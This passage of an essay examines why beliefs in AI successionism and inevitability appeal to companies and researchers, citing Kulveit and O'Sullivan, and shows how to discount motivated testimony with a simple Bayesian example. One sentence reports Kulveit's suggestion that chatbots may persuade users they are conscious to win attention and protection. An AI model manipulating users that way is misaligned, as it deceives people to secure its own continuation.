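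O'Sullivan explains why the idea of inevitability appeals to companies and investors, and Jan Kulveit, in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, tries to explain why it appeals to individual researchers. Many people who work on AI know the arguments that it could end in disaster but, like nearly everyone, want to think of themselves as good. Many also feel sad that machines may make human achievement pointless, though they grew up believing that progress makes life better. Kulveit expects ideas that relieve this tension to spread whether or not they are true. An engineer who believes that machines are humanity's rightful heirs, or that succession is inevitable, can keep the job without feeling guilty.

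Successionism is only one of several beliefs that would help. Kulveit also mentions the beliefs that it is better for the good guys to build AI first and that the risk is not that high, both of which are probably much more common. He adds that AI systems may spread such ideas themselves, since a chatbot that convinces users it is conscious is more likely to keep their attention and protection.

Readers of the essay raised two good objections. One thought it bad form to psychoanalyse opponents before answering their arguments, and pointed out that someone could write a similar essay about people who fear AI, because believing that doom is near can also make people feel important and bind them together. Kulveit acknowledged similar concerns about that belief and said he had made notes on it. Another reader doubted that successionists feel any tension. Perhaps they have always assumed that new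 technology turns out well, and have never felt the grief that Kulveit thinks they are escaping.

Correctly explaining why people hold a belief does not show that the belief is false. A company profits when people believe its vaccine works, but the vaccine may still work. Kulveit says he is leaving aside whether successionist claims are true, and O'Sullivan's account of who gains from talk of superintelligence does not establish whether anyone will build it. That depends partly on how fast AI research is speeding up and whether governments can agree on limits.

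Such explanations can reduce the weight of the believers' own testimony. Suppose an AI executive has a 90 percent chance of calling superintelligence inevitable if it is, and an 80 percent chance if it is not, because the claim is good for business either way. Someone who started at 50 percent should then move only to 53 percent (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8)) on hearing the executive say it. The same discount applies to a campaigner who would predict disaster whatever the evidence, but not to evidence that outsiders can check, such as a machine-checked proof or a treaty that countries have kept for decades.
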